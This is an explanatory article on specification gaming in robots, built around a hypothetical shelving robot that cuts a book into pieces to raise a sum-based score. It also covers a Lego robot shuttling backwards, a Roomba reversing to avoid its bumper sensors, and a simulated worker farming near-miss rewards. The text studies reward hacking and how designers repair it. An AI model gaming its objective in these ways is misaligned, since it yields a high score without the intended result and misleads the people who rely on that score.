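# Specification gaming in robots: the shelving robot and the recorded cases

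## What specification gaming is, and what is different about a robot

Specification gaming is behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", as Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) defined it in *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI laboratory DeepMind. A student who copies a classmate's homework games the marking scheme by handing in right answers without learning anything. Programs that learn by trial and error do the same in computer games and physics simulators, and robots have occasionally done it on real hardware. Many researchers call it reward hacking, a name that fits best where a system learns from a numerical reward. When a robot games its specification, it can damage an object or a machine. The shelving robot, for example, divides a book to fill several shelf locations.

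### One household task and the words for its parts

Suppose someone wants a household robot to clear away a dirty mug. The person wants a tidy kitchen and an unbroken mug, but the goal given to the robot is narrower. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar robot to introduce specification gaming.

A robot's **objective** is the formal statement of what it should achieve, for instance "the mug is inside the sink". Its **reward** is a number it receives after its actions, perhaps 1 when the mug lands in the sink, with a deduction if the mug breaks. Training aims to make the total reward as large as possible. A designer may add small rewards for carrying the mug closer, because a robot that is rewarded only at the end has little to learn from. Adding intermediate rewards like these is called **reward shaping**. The **policy** is the rule, usually learned, by which the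 robot chooses its next action from what it observes, and the **action space** is the set of actions it is able and permitted to take. The **success detector** decides whether the mug has arrived. It may be a sensor, a program, a model or a person, and in this example it could be a camera over the sink with software that recognises mugs.

No instrument measures tidiness, so a designer has to use a measurable stand-in, or **proxy**, such as "the camera sees a mug in the sink". Proxies can work well until something optimises them, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. A robot that cleans more normally uses more bleach, so a designer might reward it for the bleach it uses. The robot could then earn its reward by pouring bleach down the drain.

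### How a machine finds the best-scoring behaviour

In reinforcement learning the robot tries an action, receives a reward and observes what has changed. The learning algorithm then adjusts the policy so that actions which led to high totals become more likely, and the cycle repeats. As, Tirumala and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*, use the standard definition of the quantity to maximise. Term by term, it is:

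$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^{2}r_2+\gamma^{3}r_3+\dots\,]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, and $r_0, r_1, r_2, \ldots$ are the rewards the robot receives at successive steps. Each reward depends on the state of the world and the robot's action at that step. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the possible random outcomes.

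The formula doesn't include the designer's intention. Suppose the mug robot earns 1 only when a mug lands in the sink, with $\gamma = 0.99$. Counting from the first delivery, a policy that delivers the mug and stops earns 1, while one that lifts the mug out and drops it back every 20 steps earns $1 + 0.99^{20} + 0.99^{40} + \dots$, or about 5.5. If the robot finds this loop, a good learning algorithm will favor it. Amodei and colleagues described a similar case in an office, where a robot rewarded for cleaning up messes may make messes in order to clean them.

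Evolutionary search reaches the same result through a process like breeding. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure for a legged robot. The computer starts with many candidate controllers and scores each with a fitness function, such as the distance the robot covers before it falls. It copies the best ones with small random changes, discards the rest and scores the new generation.

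Planning needs no practice. A planner uses a model that predicts the effect of each action to compare courses of action, and the robot carries out the one with the best predicted score. According to As and colleagues, planning can solve the same maximisation problem if the designer knows both the reward and how the world responds to actions, which is rare in robotics. Gaming does not depend on learning, since a planner with a carelessly written goal condition can go wrong on its first attempt.

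Krakovna and colleagues point out that better search makes the problem worse, because a strong algorithm finds intricate loopholes that a weak one may miss. Better search also produces welcome surprises. They give the example of Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move astonished experts and helped AlphaGo win the game. They place good and bad surprises on one spectrum and offer no objective way to divide it. To call a behaviour gaming, one therefore needs to know what the designer wanted, and the objective alone is not enough to work that out.

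### What does not count as gaming

Specification gaming is different from hardware failure. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a small four-legged robot that learns to walk on a real floor. Its feet wore through, one leg broke (the builders noticed a missing screw), its legs caught in its own cables, and the motors of a cheaper version overheated. Faults like these usually worsen both the score and the intended result. In specification gaming, the score stays high but the intended result is missing. Krakovna and colleagues attribute this to the task description, with the learning algorithm working as it should. The distinction can be hard to draw when the success detector is wrong. If a camera fails and happens to report success, that is a malfunction, but it is gaming if the policy has learned to cause the false report.

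Side effects are more closely related to specification gaming. A **side effect** is a change to the world that the objective does not mention and the designer would not want. In the standard illustration, from Amodei and colleagues, a robot moving a box across a room knocks over a vase in its way. The robot has done its job, but it has damaged something the designer left out of the objective. Subtracting reward for broken vases helps only with vases, and a room holds too many breakable things to list. In the same paper's examples of reward hacking, the robot earns its reward while the office stays dirty. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might disable its own vision, cover the mess with something opaque, or hide from the people who would point out new messes.

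The third source of confusion is a wrong goal learned from a correct reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a simulated world where an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, a red "expert" visited the spheres correctly, and the agent learned that following it earned reward. The researchers then replaced the expert with a red "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed that one too and received negative reward. Because the reward was accurate throughout, the agent's low score distinguishes this failure from specification gaming, in which the agent scores well. This check is harder on a working robot, because often nobody computes the reward after training.

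### A flawed score or a missing constraint

Dharna and colleagues sort reward hacking by where the designer's mistake lies. Sometimes the score is flawed. If the software monitoring the sink accepts any round white object, a saucer will earn the reward meant for a mug. In other cases the score is reasonable but the environment lacks a constraint that the designer took for granted, as when a simulator lets the gripper push a mug through the side of the sink. Designers fix a flawed score by changing the reward and a missing constraint by changing the environment.

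Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between flawed scores and weaknesses of the environment "necessarily fuzzy", as two of their cases show. Agents trained to fight small battles in the computer game StarCraft II learned to run out of the area in which they had control, where the game's built-in AI took over their units and fought rather well. The researchers fixed this by rewriting the area's boundary logic, so Dharna and colleagues classed the case as a weakness of the environment. If the researchers had instead subtracted reward for each handover, Dharna and colleagues would have classed the same behaviour under flawed scores. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiding team picked up a wall and kept running with it across an endless plain. The researchers changed both the environment and the score, enclosing the playing area and adding a penalty for leaving it.

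So the division is a better guide to repairs than to behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues avoid the division by using "task specification" for the reward and the training environment together. They also treat a simulator bug as one kind of false assumption about how the world works, which a designer can make about a real kitchen as easily as about a simulated one. The remedy differs because a programmer can correct a simulator's physics, but the owner of a physical robot can only change the score, the action space or the room.

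### What a body changes

An agent that experiments in a video game risks some points, but a robot can destroy itself or something else, and no one can reload the scene. Amodei and colleagues want their cleaning robot to try different ways of mopping, but not to put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Engineers often handle such dangers by programming in rules, such as one that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when the dangers are few and the engineers know them all, but a loophole in the objective is by definition something they did not think of.

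Trials on hardware are also slow. Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025) estimate in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* that a two-legged robot needs tens of millions of interactions to learn a stable gait. On hardware that would take months of continuous operation, with wear, bad falls and a person standing by to reset the machine. The Open Ant, however, learned to walk in about an hour with two quite different algorithms, one of which made a decision every 0.12 seconds, or roughly 40,000 in an 80-minute run. But its builders gave it oversized motors and joints that cannot make its legs collide, and chose a back-and-forth task so that nobody had to carry it back to the start, whereas a walking humanoid has to be picked up each time it falls.

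Then there is the matter of what the robot, and whoever scores it, can see. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate the state of the world from the observations that sensors deliver. A simulator can hand over the true state, including the exact position of the mug. A real robot has camera images and joint readings, and the reward often depends on equipment of the same kind. On the Open Ant, an overhead webcam tracks a printed marker on the robot's body, and the reward at each step is

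$$r_t = (\mathbf{p}_t - \mathbf{p}_{t-1})^{\top}\mathbf{u}_t$$

where $\mathbf{p}_t$ is the robot's position and $\mathbf{u}_t$ the direction in which it should be walking. The formula rewards progress, but the $\mathbf{p}_t$ that goes into it is the webcam's reading. Anything that shifted the reading without moving the robot would pay just as well. Lupu and colleagues report no such trick. Amodei and colleagues make the general point that a reward always has to be computed somewhere, in a sensor or a set of transistors, and a robot that can act widely enough on its surroundings might reach that place.

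Hardware also changes with use. Walking wore holes in the Open Ant's feet and ground fine dust out of the fibreboard floor, and the dust changed the friction under the robot. The same policy may therefore earn a different reward later, even though no one has changed the objective.

### Why most robots learn in simulation

For these reasons, researchers do most of their reinforcement learning for robots in simulation. A simulated fall breaks nothing, and according to Aljalbout and colleagues, modern simulators can run thousands of robots at once. Lupu and colleagues trained 2,304 policies on a simulated version of their robot, each for the equivalent of about 13 hours. One physical robot would have needed more than three years of uninterrupted walking to do the same.

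Bao and colleagues report that nearly all modern research on robot locomotion involves training a policy in simulation and then transferring it to hardware. Across robots in general, most existing systems learn either in a simulator or from a fixed set of recorded demonstrations, according to As and colleagues. They also carried out more than 100 training runs directly on the hardware, using three kinds of robot, but they started from policies already trained in simulation.

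Simulation brings its own loopholes because simulators only approximate the real world. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can score very well purely by exploiting a simulator's errors, and that running such a policy on a real robot may endanger the robot and the people near it. In early experiments with the simulated Ant, policies earned high rewards by jittering the feet rapidly, which slid the body forward across the virtual floor. The physical robot could not move that way, so the researchers adjusted the simulator's contact settings until the sliding stopped. Among later policies that did walk on the real floor, the best performer in simulation came only sixth on hardware.

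It therefore matters where a case took place. A **physical case** happened on real hardware, a **simulated case** happened in a computer model, and a **hypothetical case** is one that somebody only imagined. The label depends on where the gaming happened, so the jittering Ant is a simulated case even though a physical Ant exists. The StarCraft and hide-and-seek agents are also simulated cases. The mug robot and the office-cleaning robot are hypothetical cases.

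## The shelving robot that divides a book

A library catalogue can list one book in several locations. A history of dye-making, for example, might be listed under chemistry, history and new arrivals. Suppose the library owns one copy, and the librarian wants the whole book in any one of those three places. A programmer gives a shelving robot the catalogue and an objective that counts how many of the listed locations hold the book. The robot cuts the book into three and puts a piece in each location, which earns the highest possible score.

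This case is hypothetical. There seems to be no published report of a robot dividing a book, on hardware or in simulation. Existing library robots handle whole books. *Trixi the Librarian* (Wieczorek, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a PR2, a two-armed, wheeled research robot, that recognises books with its cameras and rearranges them on a shelf. In experiments, it could repeatedly sort three books.

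The case is still useful, because the arithmetic is short and most of its ingredients turn up separately in real systems.

### What the pieces earn

The programmer's objective is a sum over the three locations:

$$R=\sum_{\ell=1}^{3}\,[\text{some part of the book is at location } \ell\,]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 when it is false. A whole book in one location earns 1, and three pieces in three locations earn 3. The librarian's wish looks similar on paper:

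$$R_{\text{intended}}=\max_{\ell}\,[\text{the whole book is at location } \ell\,]$$

The programmer wrote a sum instead of the maximum the librarian needed, and wrote "some part" where the librarian meant "the whole". Both mistakes are easy to make because the programmer's formula and the intended one give the same result as long as the book stays in one piece and inside one location.

A programmer who worries about damage might subtract a penalty $c$ for each cut. Dividing a book into $n$ pieces takes $n-1$ cuts, so the total reward is $n-(n-1)c$.

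| Cost per cut | Whole book | Two pieces | Three pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

With a penalty of 0.2 per cut, the pieces still score 2.6, compared with 1 for the whole book. Their advantage is $(n-1)(1-c)$, which stays positive until the penalty $c$ reaches 1, however many locations the catalogue lists. The robot has no reason to make only some of the cuts, because each one raises the score if $c$ is below 1 and lowers it if $c$ is above 1.

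A flat fine for each damaged book works differently. With three locations, the pieces earn 2 more than the whole book, so the fine has to exceed 2. With five locations, it has to exceed 4. A fine of 2.5 would therefore stop the robot from dividing the dye-making book, but not a book catalogued under five locations.

Suppose the programmer stops adjusting the reward amounts and instead requires an intact book, so that pieces earn nothing. If the chemistry and history sections are next to each other on the same shelf, the robot can still earn 2 by wedging the intact book across the boundary, with part of it in each section. The programmer may then require the whole book to be inside one location. If paper labels mark the locations, a robot that can move the labels could slide all three onto the same stretch of shelf and earn 3. And if each placement earns a reward, the robot can keep collecting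 rewards by carrying the book back and forth between locations. Wheeled robots have learned loops of this kind.

Each of these repairs blocks one solution but keeps the sum. Replacing the sum with the maximum would remove the reward for dividing, wedging and relabelling, because filling a second location would add nothing.

The shelving robot raises its score by damaging the book, whereas the box-moving robot described by Amodei and colleagues gains nothing by breaking the vase. Greater care and better sensors would make the shelving robot's cuts neater but would not stop it from cutting.

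### What a robot would need in order to do it

A robot can earn reward by dividing a book only if one of its actions can cut or tear the book, its representation of the world lets pieces count as the book, and its success detector accepts the pieces. Existing systems often don't meet all three conditions, usually for reasons unrelated to protecting books.

Many robot programs choose their actions from a short menu. *Compiling and Benchmarking Task-State Horizons for Embodied Agents* (2026) includes a task in which an agent has to put two books into a slot of a bookshelf. The agent can open something, close it, grab it, put it in somewhere, or stop. No sequence of these actions cuts a book, but the agent can open one. That is enough for the wedging solution, because an open book takes up more shelf space than a closed one.

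Other robots control their joints and grippers directly instead of choosing from a menu of actions. Two arms that can lift a heavy book may well be able to pull it apart, even if nobody programmed a tearing action. A robot that learns by trial and error would still have to tear a book by accident before it could learn that tearing increases its reward. With a physical robot, someone would probably notice the torn book. In simulation, a book could tear only if the simulator modelled tearing.

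The representation matters just as much. *Benchmark Results for Bookshelf Organization Problem as Mixed Integer Nonlinear Program* (2022) treats inserting a book into an occupied shelf as an optimisation problem. Each book has a position, an angle and whole-number variables that record whether it is standing upright, lying on its left or right side, or leaning left or right against a neighbour or the wall. The number of books, including the new one, is fixed, and none of the possible states is half a book, so a solver would never divide one, however carelessly the objective was written.

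The detector could also block the trick. A*STAR's *High tech librarian knows its books* (2016) describes how some libraries put radio tags in their books, each with a unique label. Staff can scan the tags with a handheld reader, or "smart shelves" with several antennas can register them automatically. If the robot cuts a tagged book into three, the tag stays with one piece and the shelves register only one location. After two cuts at 0.2 each, the robot ends up with 0.6, less than it would have earned by shelving the book properly. A sensor that only checks whether a slot is occupied would accept all three pieces. However, a tag may register just as well without the book.

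### What formal shelving goals contain

Researchers have defined several shelving tasks precisely enough for a program or an evaluator to score. None of the three below requires the books to stay intact.

BEHAVIOR, a benchmark of simulated household activities from Stanford, includes a task of sorting two textbooks, three comic books and two notebooks on a shelf. At the start, four of the seven items are inside a bookcase, and each of the other three lies on top of an item of a different kind. The goal, defined using only the relations "inside" and "ontop", is for the items to be inside the bookcase, stacked with others of their own kind. Each item has its own identifier, such as "textbook.n.01_1". If a robot tore that textbook in half, the result of the goal check would depend on which half, if either, kept the identifier.

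*Embodied Playground* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents 410 simulated robot tasks, 20 of which involve a bookshelf and a pair of robot arms. The placement rules require books to stand upright in a packed row on the middle shelf and display objects to sit on the top shelf with set spacing and orientation. Crates or boxes go at the bottom, and trash goes in the bin. The robot must have let go of everything, the objects must be still, and all the placement rules must hold continuously for half a second. The rules cover a book's position and motion but not its condition.

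*ω-0* (2026), which concerns humanoid robots that move about and handle objects at the same time, includes a task card with the instruction "Put the books on the table onto the bookshelf." The card requires that each book have a stable resting place and that all the books remain on the shelf at the end. A person reading it would assume that the books should stay whole, and a robot directed by a language model might act on the same assumption.

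The same researchers do write protective conditions where they expect damage. In the fruit-collecting task that accompanies the book task in *ω-0*, the robot must not drop or overturn its basket. In some Embodied Playground tasks, robot arms operate a launcher and shoot at targets, and the designers specify how much force breaks a pane of glass and which objects the shot must spare. When a scene contains protected objects, the evaluator keeps checking for at least three seconds after the last required hit. In one household task, the robot must clear a writing area without disturbing a colleague's belongings. Embodied Playground also has general failure categories for excessive force, forbidden contact and dropped objects, and a recorded violation counts against the robot for the rest of the attempt. Tearing a book might well fall into one of these categories, although the bookshelf rules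 don't explicitly ban it.

Complete rules are hard to write, even for professional test builders. Chen and colleagues audited 645 failed attempts by the AI model GPT-6-Astra and found that in 574 the model had received an incomplete description of some rule or threshold that the evaluator enforced. The model also had trouble shelving books honestly. In the main test set, it completed none of the five bookshelf tasks under any of the four starting conditions, even though it had up to two attempts at each and access to positions and other data that a real robot would have to estimate from camera images.

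Leaving intactness out of these goals doesn't by itself give a robot a reason to cut a book. In the BEHAVIOR task, a textbook belongs in one bookcase, and the goal is either met or not. A robot that tears the cover while shelving the book may pass, but it gains nothing from the tear. The imaginary shelving robot has no penalty for damage either, but its reward is a sum, so cutting a book raises its score. A designer reviewing a goal would have to check both whether damage goes unpenalized and whether it is rewarded. The second problem may be added to the first late, when someone turns a pass-or-fail check into a count to give a learning robot more frequent feedback.

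### A toy that broke when a robot picked it up

The nearest real counterpart to the divided book involves a Lego toy. Curtis, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *Long-Horizon Manipulation of Unknown Objects via Task and Motion Planning*, built a system that lets a PR2 handle objects it has never seen before. The system has no list of the objects in the scene and no names for them, so its goals refer to objects in general. One goal is:

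$$\forall\,obj.\ \exists\,region.\ \mathrm{On}(obj,region)\wedge \mathrm{Is}(region,\text{blue})$$

In words, every object is on some region, and that region is blue.

The system takes an image with depth, divides it into separate objects, and plans a sequence using four kinds of action: moving the empty hand, moving while holding something, picking up, and placing. The robot carries out the first action, then takes a new image and plans again. The system stops when the planner returns an empty plan, which means the goal already holds. Curtis and colleagues repeated five tasks five times each on the physical robot, which succeeded in 24 of the 25 trials.

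In a separate demonstration, an object made of loosely attached Lego bricks broke into three pieces when the robot tried to pick it up. The next image showed three objects, so the system made a new plan and put all three on the blue region, which satisfied the goal. The system does not track objects from one image to the next, so it had no record that the pieces had been a single toy.

The breakage happened on real hardware, but it was an accident that made the robot's job longer, not a case of specification gaming. The planner could not have chosen to break the object, because its description of picking up an object doesn't include breaking it. The demonstration does show that two elements of the divided-book case can occur in a working robot, because this robot represented the pieces as separate objects and they passed its final check.

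A small change to the objective would reward the robot for breaking objects. If the score were the number of objects on the blue region, the intact toy would earn 1 and the broken toy 3, and a learning robot that had dropped a few toys could start breaking them for the higher score. It might not need to break anything. In one run, the software that separates objects mistook an intact cracker box for two objects touching each other, so that box would earn 2.

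The goal that Curtis and colleagues used has the opposite weakness. It covers only the objects that the system can perceive, so it is easier to satisfy when fewer objects are in view. In their single failed trial, a box twisted as the robot lifted it and knocked a tennis ball to the end of the table, out of the robot's reach. The ball was still in the camera's view, so the goal remained unsatisfied and the planner found no way to finish. If the ball had rolled out of view, the remaining objects could have satisfied the goal without it. Curtis and colleagues describe memory for objects that have dropped out of view as critical to making the system robust.

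### Why omitted features lose out

A librarian values many things that a programmer may forget to include in the robot's objective, such as keeping books intact. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies such omissions in general and examines when it is harmful to optimise an objective that covers only some of what a person cares about. The paper uses "robot" to mean any AI system.

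In their model, a list of $L$ numbers, $s=(s_1,\dots,s_L)$, describes the state of the world. Each number measures something the person values, and higher is better. The person's utility $U(s)$ increases with every one of them. The world cannot supply everything at once, so a state is possible only if

$$C(s)\le 0$$

where $C$ also increases with every attribute. One can think of $C$ as a budget: more of anything uses up room. Each attribute $i$ has a floor, $b_i$, below which it cannot fall. The person gives the robot a proxy utility that depends on only $J$ of the $L$ attributes, with $J<L$. The robot then changes the world gradually, always staying within the budget, until the proxy is as high as it can go. If the proxy has no upper limit, it keeps rising.

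Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. The proof is an exchange argument. Suppose the robot has finished but some omitted attribute is still above its floor. Lowering that attribute a little frees some of the budget without changing the proxy, which doesn't depend on it. The robot can then use the freed budget to raise an attribute that the proxy does include. The new state is possible and has a higher proxy score, so the robot had not finished.

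This is why the robot takes resources from features that its objective omits, even when the objective doesn't penalize those features. Taking the resources doesn't lower its score, and it can use them for features that the objective does measure.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising income, engagement quality, variety of posts and community well-being, but they include only income and engagement quality in the proxy. Utility is the sum of the four quantities, and the budget limits the sum of their squares to 100.

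In an invented example, each attribute has a floor of zero, income and engagement start at 1, and variety and well-being start at 7. The squares add up to 100 and the utility is 16. As the system shifts resources towards income and engagement, utility rises at first, reaching its maximum of 20 when all four numbers equal 5. The system keeps going because its proxy is still rising. It ends with income and engagement at about 7.07 each and the other two at zero. Utility has then fallen to about 14.1, below where it started, while the proxy has risen from 2 to about 14.1. Anyone who checked halfway would have seen both measures improve.

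The first theorem says nothing about how bad the final state is. As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note, it may not even be suboptimal. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss can be as large as one likes. For every level of utility $u$, consider the set

$$\{\,s : C(s)\le 0 \ \text{ and }\ U(s)\ge u\,\}$$

which contains the states that are within the budget and at least as good as $u$. The theorem requires this set to be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, if someone pushes the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable. It also requires the floor of at least one omitted attribute to be low enough. When both conditions hold, optimising the proxy sooner or later brings utility below $u$, whatever algorithm the robot uses.

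The proof uses the exchange argument again. Because the set is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy score. Lowering an omitted attribute in that state leaves slack that can be used to raise the proxy. If the floor is low enough to permit this, the new state has a higher proxy score than any state in the set. A robot that keeps raising its proxy must therefore eventually leave the set, and every possible state outside it has a utility below $u$. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse. If the set is not compact for some $u$, they can construct an incomplete proxy, and a way of optimising it, for which utility keeps returning to at least $u$.

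Compactness is hard to picture, so they give a more familiar situation that guarantees it. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

Sensitivity is how much extra utility a little more of the attribute brings per unit of budget it uses. The set is compact if sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows and approaches zero, if utility and budget use are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and if the budget used by each additional unit of an attribute stays above some positive minimum. In ordinary terms, a person gains less and less from more of one good thing and suffers at least as much from each further loss of another.

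They also show that the loss is avoidable in theory, for instance if the robot leaves the omitted attributes unchanged or if people keep revising its objective.

### Whether the book case fits the theorem

The book case can be put into the same form. Let $f$ be the number of filled locations, and let intactness $w$ be zero for a whole book and fall by 1 with every cut. One copy with $k$ cuts makes $k+1$ pieces, which can fill at most $k+1$ locations. So

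$$f+w\le 1$$

This is the kind of budget Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe, since filled locations and intactness both draw on it. The objective contains $f$ and omits $w$. The robot gains one filled location for each unit of intactness it gives up, which is the exchange in their proof. The mechanism still applies even though the robot makes a whole number of cuts and their model assumes gradual change.

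The model's assumptions fit the example less well. According to the first theorem, intactness should fall to its floor, which for a book is something like a pile of scraps. The robot in the example stops after two cuts because the catalogue lists only three locations, and it would keep cutting if the list were longer. The number of locations limits $f$ however much the robot cuts, and the model has no limits of this type.

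A bigger problem is that the model assumes a person values more of every attribute, including the ones in the proxy, and the librarian doesn't. The designers of the recommender do benefit from advertising income, but a second filled location is worth nothing to a librarian who wants the book in one place. It would be worth something if the aim were for readers to find the book under every heading, though a third of the book would be of little use to them. The programmer therefore made two mistakes, leaving out intactness and counting something the librarian doesn't want, and the theorem covers only the first.

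The theorem also doesn't cover the version with a penalty of 0.2 per cut, because that objective includes intactness but gives it too little weight. The robot still makes exactly the same cuts, so adding a forgotten feature to an objective gives no protection unless its weight is about right.

The second theorem's conclusion, that the loss can be arbitrarily large, does not carry over either. It depends on an omitted attribute that can fall far enough to wipe out any gain, and the harm to a book is limited. The first cut ruins the book for most purposes, so the second does less harm. This is the reverse of the diminishing-returns pattern, in which each further loss hurts at least as much as the one before. The librarian loses no more than one book for every multiple listing in the catalogue. The loss would be greater if the book were a rare manuscript, but it would still be limited.

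Finally, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot can reach the highest proxy score the budget allows. A robot that can only grab and place can't raise its score by damaging books, because it has no way to turn one book into several pieces. Its limit is $f\le 1$, as long as wedging and relabelling are also ruled out. The flawed objective is harmless in that robot, but a designer could make it destructive just by adding a blade or stronger arms.

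## Wheeled robots that earned reward by going back and forth

A robot needs only wheels to collect the same reward repeatedly, whereas dividing a book takes a blade or strong arms. A Lego robot did this on a real floor in 2004. A simulated factory worker later learned to do much the same, while a home-trained vacuum cleaner reportedly exploited a gap in its sensors instead.

### A Lego robot that reversed along its path

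The Lego case goes back to Vamplew (2004), in *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning*, a study of whether Lego's programmable robot kits are suitable for teaching the subject. Vamplew presented the refereed paper at a conference in Hobart, Tasmania. The robot learned on its own on-board computer, using an algorithm called Sarsa. The name lists what each update uses: state, action, reward, next state, next action. Sarsa keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and after each step it corrects the estimate:

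$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\,[\,r+\gamma Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. An action therefore gains value if it brings reward immediately or leads to a state from which the robot can expect more reward.

The robot had three actions: forward, left and right. It earned reward for staying on a marked path, and Vamplew expected it to drive forward and follow the bends. But the robot learned to back up by alternating left and right turns. It drove along the straight first stretch, zigzagged slowly back, and drove along it again.

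None of the three actions was "reverse", but two turns can together move a robot backwards. Suppose a two-wheeled robot turns left by running its left wheel backwards while the right wheel stands still. This moves its centre back a little. It then turns right by running the right wheel backwards, which leaves it facing its original direction but slightly further back. If each turn had instead run the two wheels in opposite directions at equal speed, the robot would have spun on the spot and ended up where it started. A designer who checks each action separately can easily miss the combined effect of two of them.

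The reward did not depend on direction. With a reward of 1 for every step on the path, a robot that slips off for three steps at each of four bends earns 88 in 100 steps, while one that goes back and forth along the straight earns 100. A robot that took every bend perfectly would also earn 100, so going round never earns more than going back and forth, and it earns less if the robot has any difficulty with the bends. Sarsa may have added to the effect, because its estimates include the reward lost through random exploratory actions, which are more likely to lead off the path at a bend.

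Vamplew added a reward for the forward action. Rewarding the robot for its position on the course would have been the obvious remedy, but its sensors were too limited for that.

This patch gives the robot less reason to shuttle, but shuttling still earns reward. Suppose the forward action earns an extra 0.5, and one forward step covers as much ground as four backward-drifting turns. Each shuttle cycle then takes five steps and earns 5.5, or 1.1 per step. A robot that follows the path and drives forward on four steps out of five earns 1.4 per step, less whatever it loses at the bends. The patch works in this example because zigzagging backward is slow. If the robot could back up as fast as it drives forward, shuttling would earn 1.25 per step, and a few slips at the bends could make shuttling the better choice again.

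This case involved a physical robot. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list that links to the post by Krakovna and colleagues, credits its entry on the robot to Vamplew, who ran the experiment, so the account is first-hand. The harm was slight, since the robot stayed on its path and only failed to make progress along it.

### The Roomba with no bumpers at the back

The Roomba story is much better known but much less well documented. It comes from a tweet by someone using the name Custard Smingleigh, who described connecting a neural network to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Smingleigh wanted it to get around without bumping into things, so the reward encouraged speed and discouraged hits on the bumper sensors. According to the tweet, "It learnt to drive backwards, because there are no bumpers on the back."

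The tweet was posted early on 8 November 2018 in Universal Time, according to the timestamp encoded in its web address. The entry in *Specification Gaming Examples* quotes it in full and credits a Tumblr blog for pointing it out. The entry lists no video, and its only original source is the tweet. The tweet leaves out details of the network, the training time, the number of runs, and whether the robot hit the furniture more or less often than before. The evidence for this physical case is therefore one person's recollection in a few sentences, which others have repeated many times.

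The story is plausible all the same. If the reward was something like

$$r=\text{speed}-c\,[\text{a bumper is pressed}]$$

then driving backwards removes the second term whatever the robot runs into, and a learning algorithm needs only to try reversing now and then to discover this. The flaw is in the success detector. Smingleigh wanted no collisions, and the bumpers registered only collisions at the front. A larger penalty $c$ would have made reversing even more attractive compared with driving forwards.

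The reward as described also gave no credit for covering the floor. The tweet doesn't mention circling, but a Roomba that drove in a small circle in the middle of an empty room would have earned the full reward for speed without any penalty for hitting the bumpers.

### A simulated worker that kept stopping a robot

Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, report the numbers that the other two cases lack. They wanted to know how a mobile robot that carries parts around a car factory might hit a person. Trying every possible human movement would take too long, so they trained a virtual worker to seek collisions. The learning agent in this study is therefore the worker, and the robot is the system under test.

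The robot ran the code of a real controller, which predicts where a person will walk and steers accordingly, but the robot, the worker and the laser scanners were all simulated. In some versions, the robot also had a backup safety stop, triggered when a scanner detected an obstacle within a set radius. At each step the worker chose a walking speed of up to 1.5 metres per second and a turning rate of up to 90 degrees per second either way. A collision counted as a safety failure unless the worker had walked into a stationary robot or run into a moving one from behind.

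Because collisions are rare at first, Huck and colleagues scored every step with a measure of risk:

$$\text{risk}=\begin{cases}100\left(1+\dfrac{v_H\,v_R}{v_{H}^{\max}\,v_{R}^{\max}}\right) & \text{if worker and robot collide}\\[2mm] e^{-d} & \text{if they are apart and the robot is moving}\\[1mm] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $v_H$ and $v_R$ are the speeds of the human and the robot, and $d$ is the distance between them. A collision scores between 100 and 200, depending on the speeds. A near miss scores less than 1, but the worker can have many of them. In the first version of the experiment, the reward was the sum of the risk over every step of an attempt. An attempt ended when the robot reached its destination, when a critical collision happened, or after 30 seconds.

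The worker often learned to walk in front of the robot and set off a safety stop, then step out of the scanner's field so the robot started again. It repeated this until time ran out. In some runs it did this so persistently that the simulation stalled completely. The researchers added a rule that ended an attempt if the worker stayed in the scanner's field for long without a collision, which reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

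It is unclear whether this behaviour earned more than a collision. The scanner has a radius of 1.25 metres, so when the robot is moving and the worker is at the edge of the field, the risk is about $e^{-1.25}\approx 0.29$ per step. At that rate the worker needs about 350 steps to match the gentlest collision, or roughly 12 steps per second over a 30-second attempt, and the robot is stationary for part of that time. The worker might instead have settled on near misses because it encountered them constantly and collisions rarely. Either way, the test was failing at its purpose, because someone who saw the worker circle the robot without a collision might have concluded that the robot was safe.

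Huck and colleagues then changed the reward from the sum of the risks to their maximum. The worker received no reward until the last step, when its reward was the highest risk of the whole attempt. Fifty near misses at 0.29 now earned a total of 0.29, while one collision earned at least 100. The researchers found no reward hacking in the runs with this reward.

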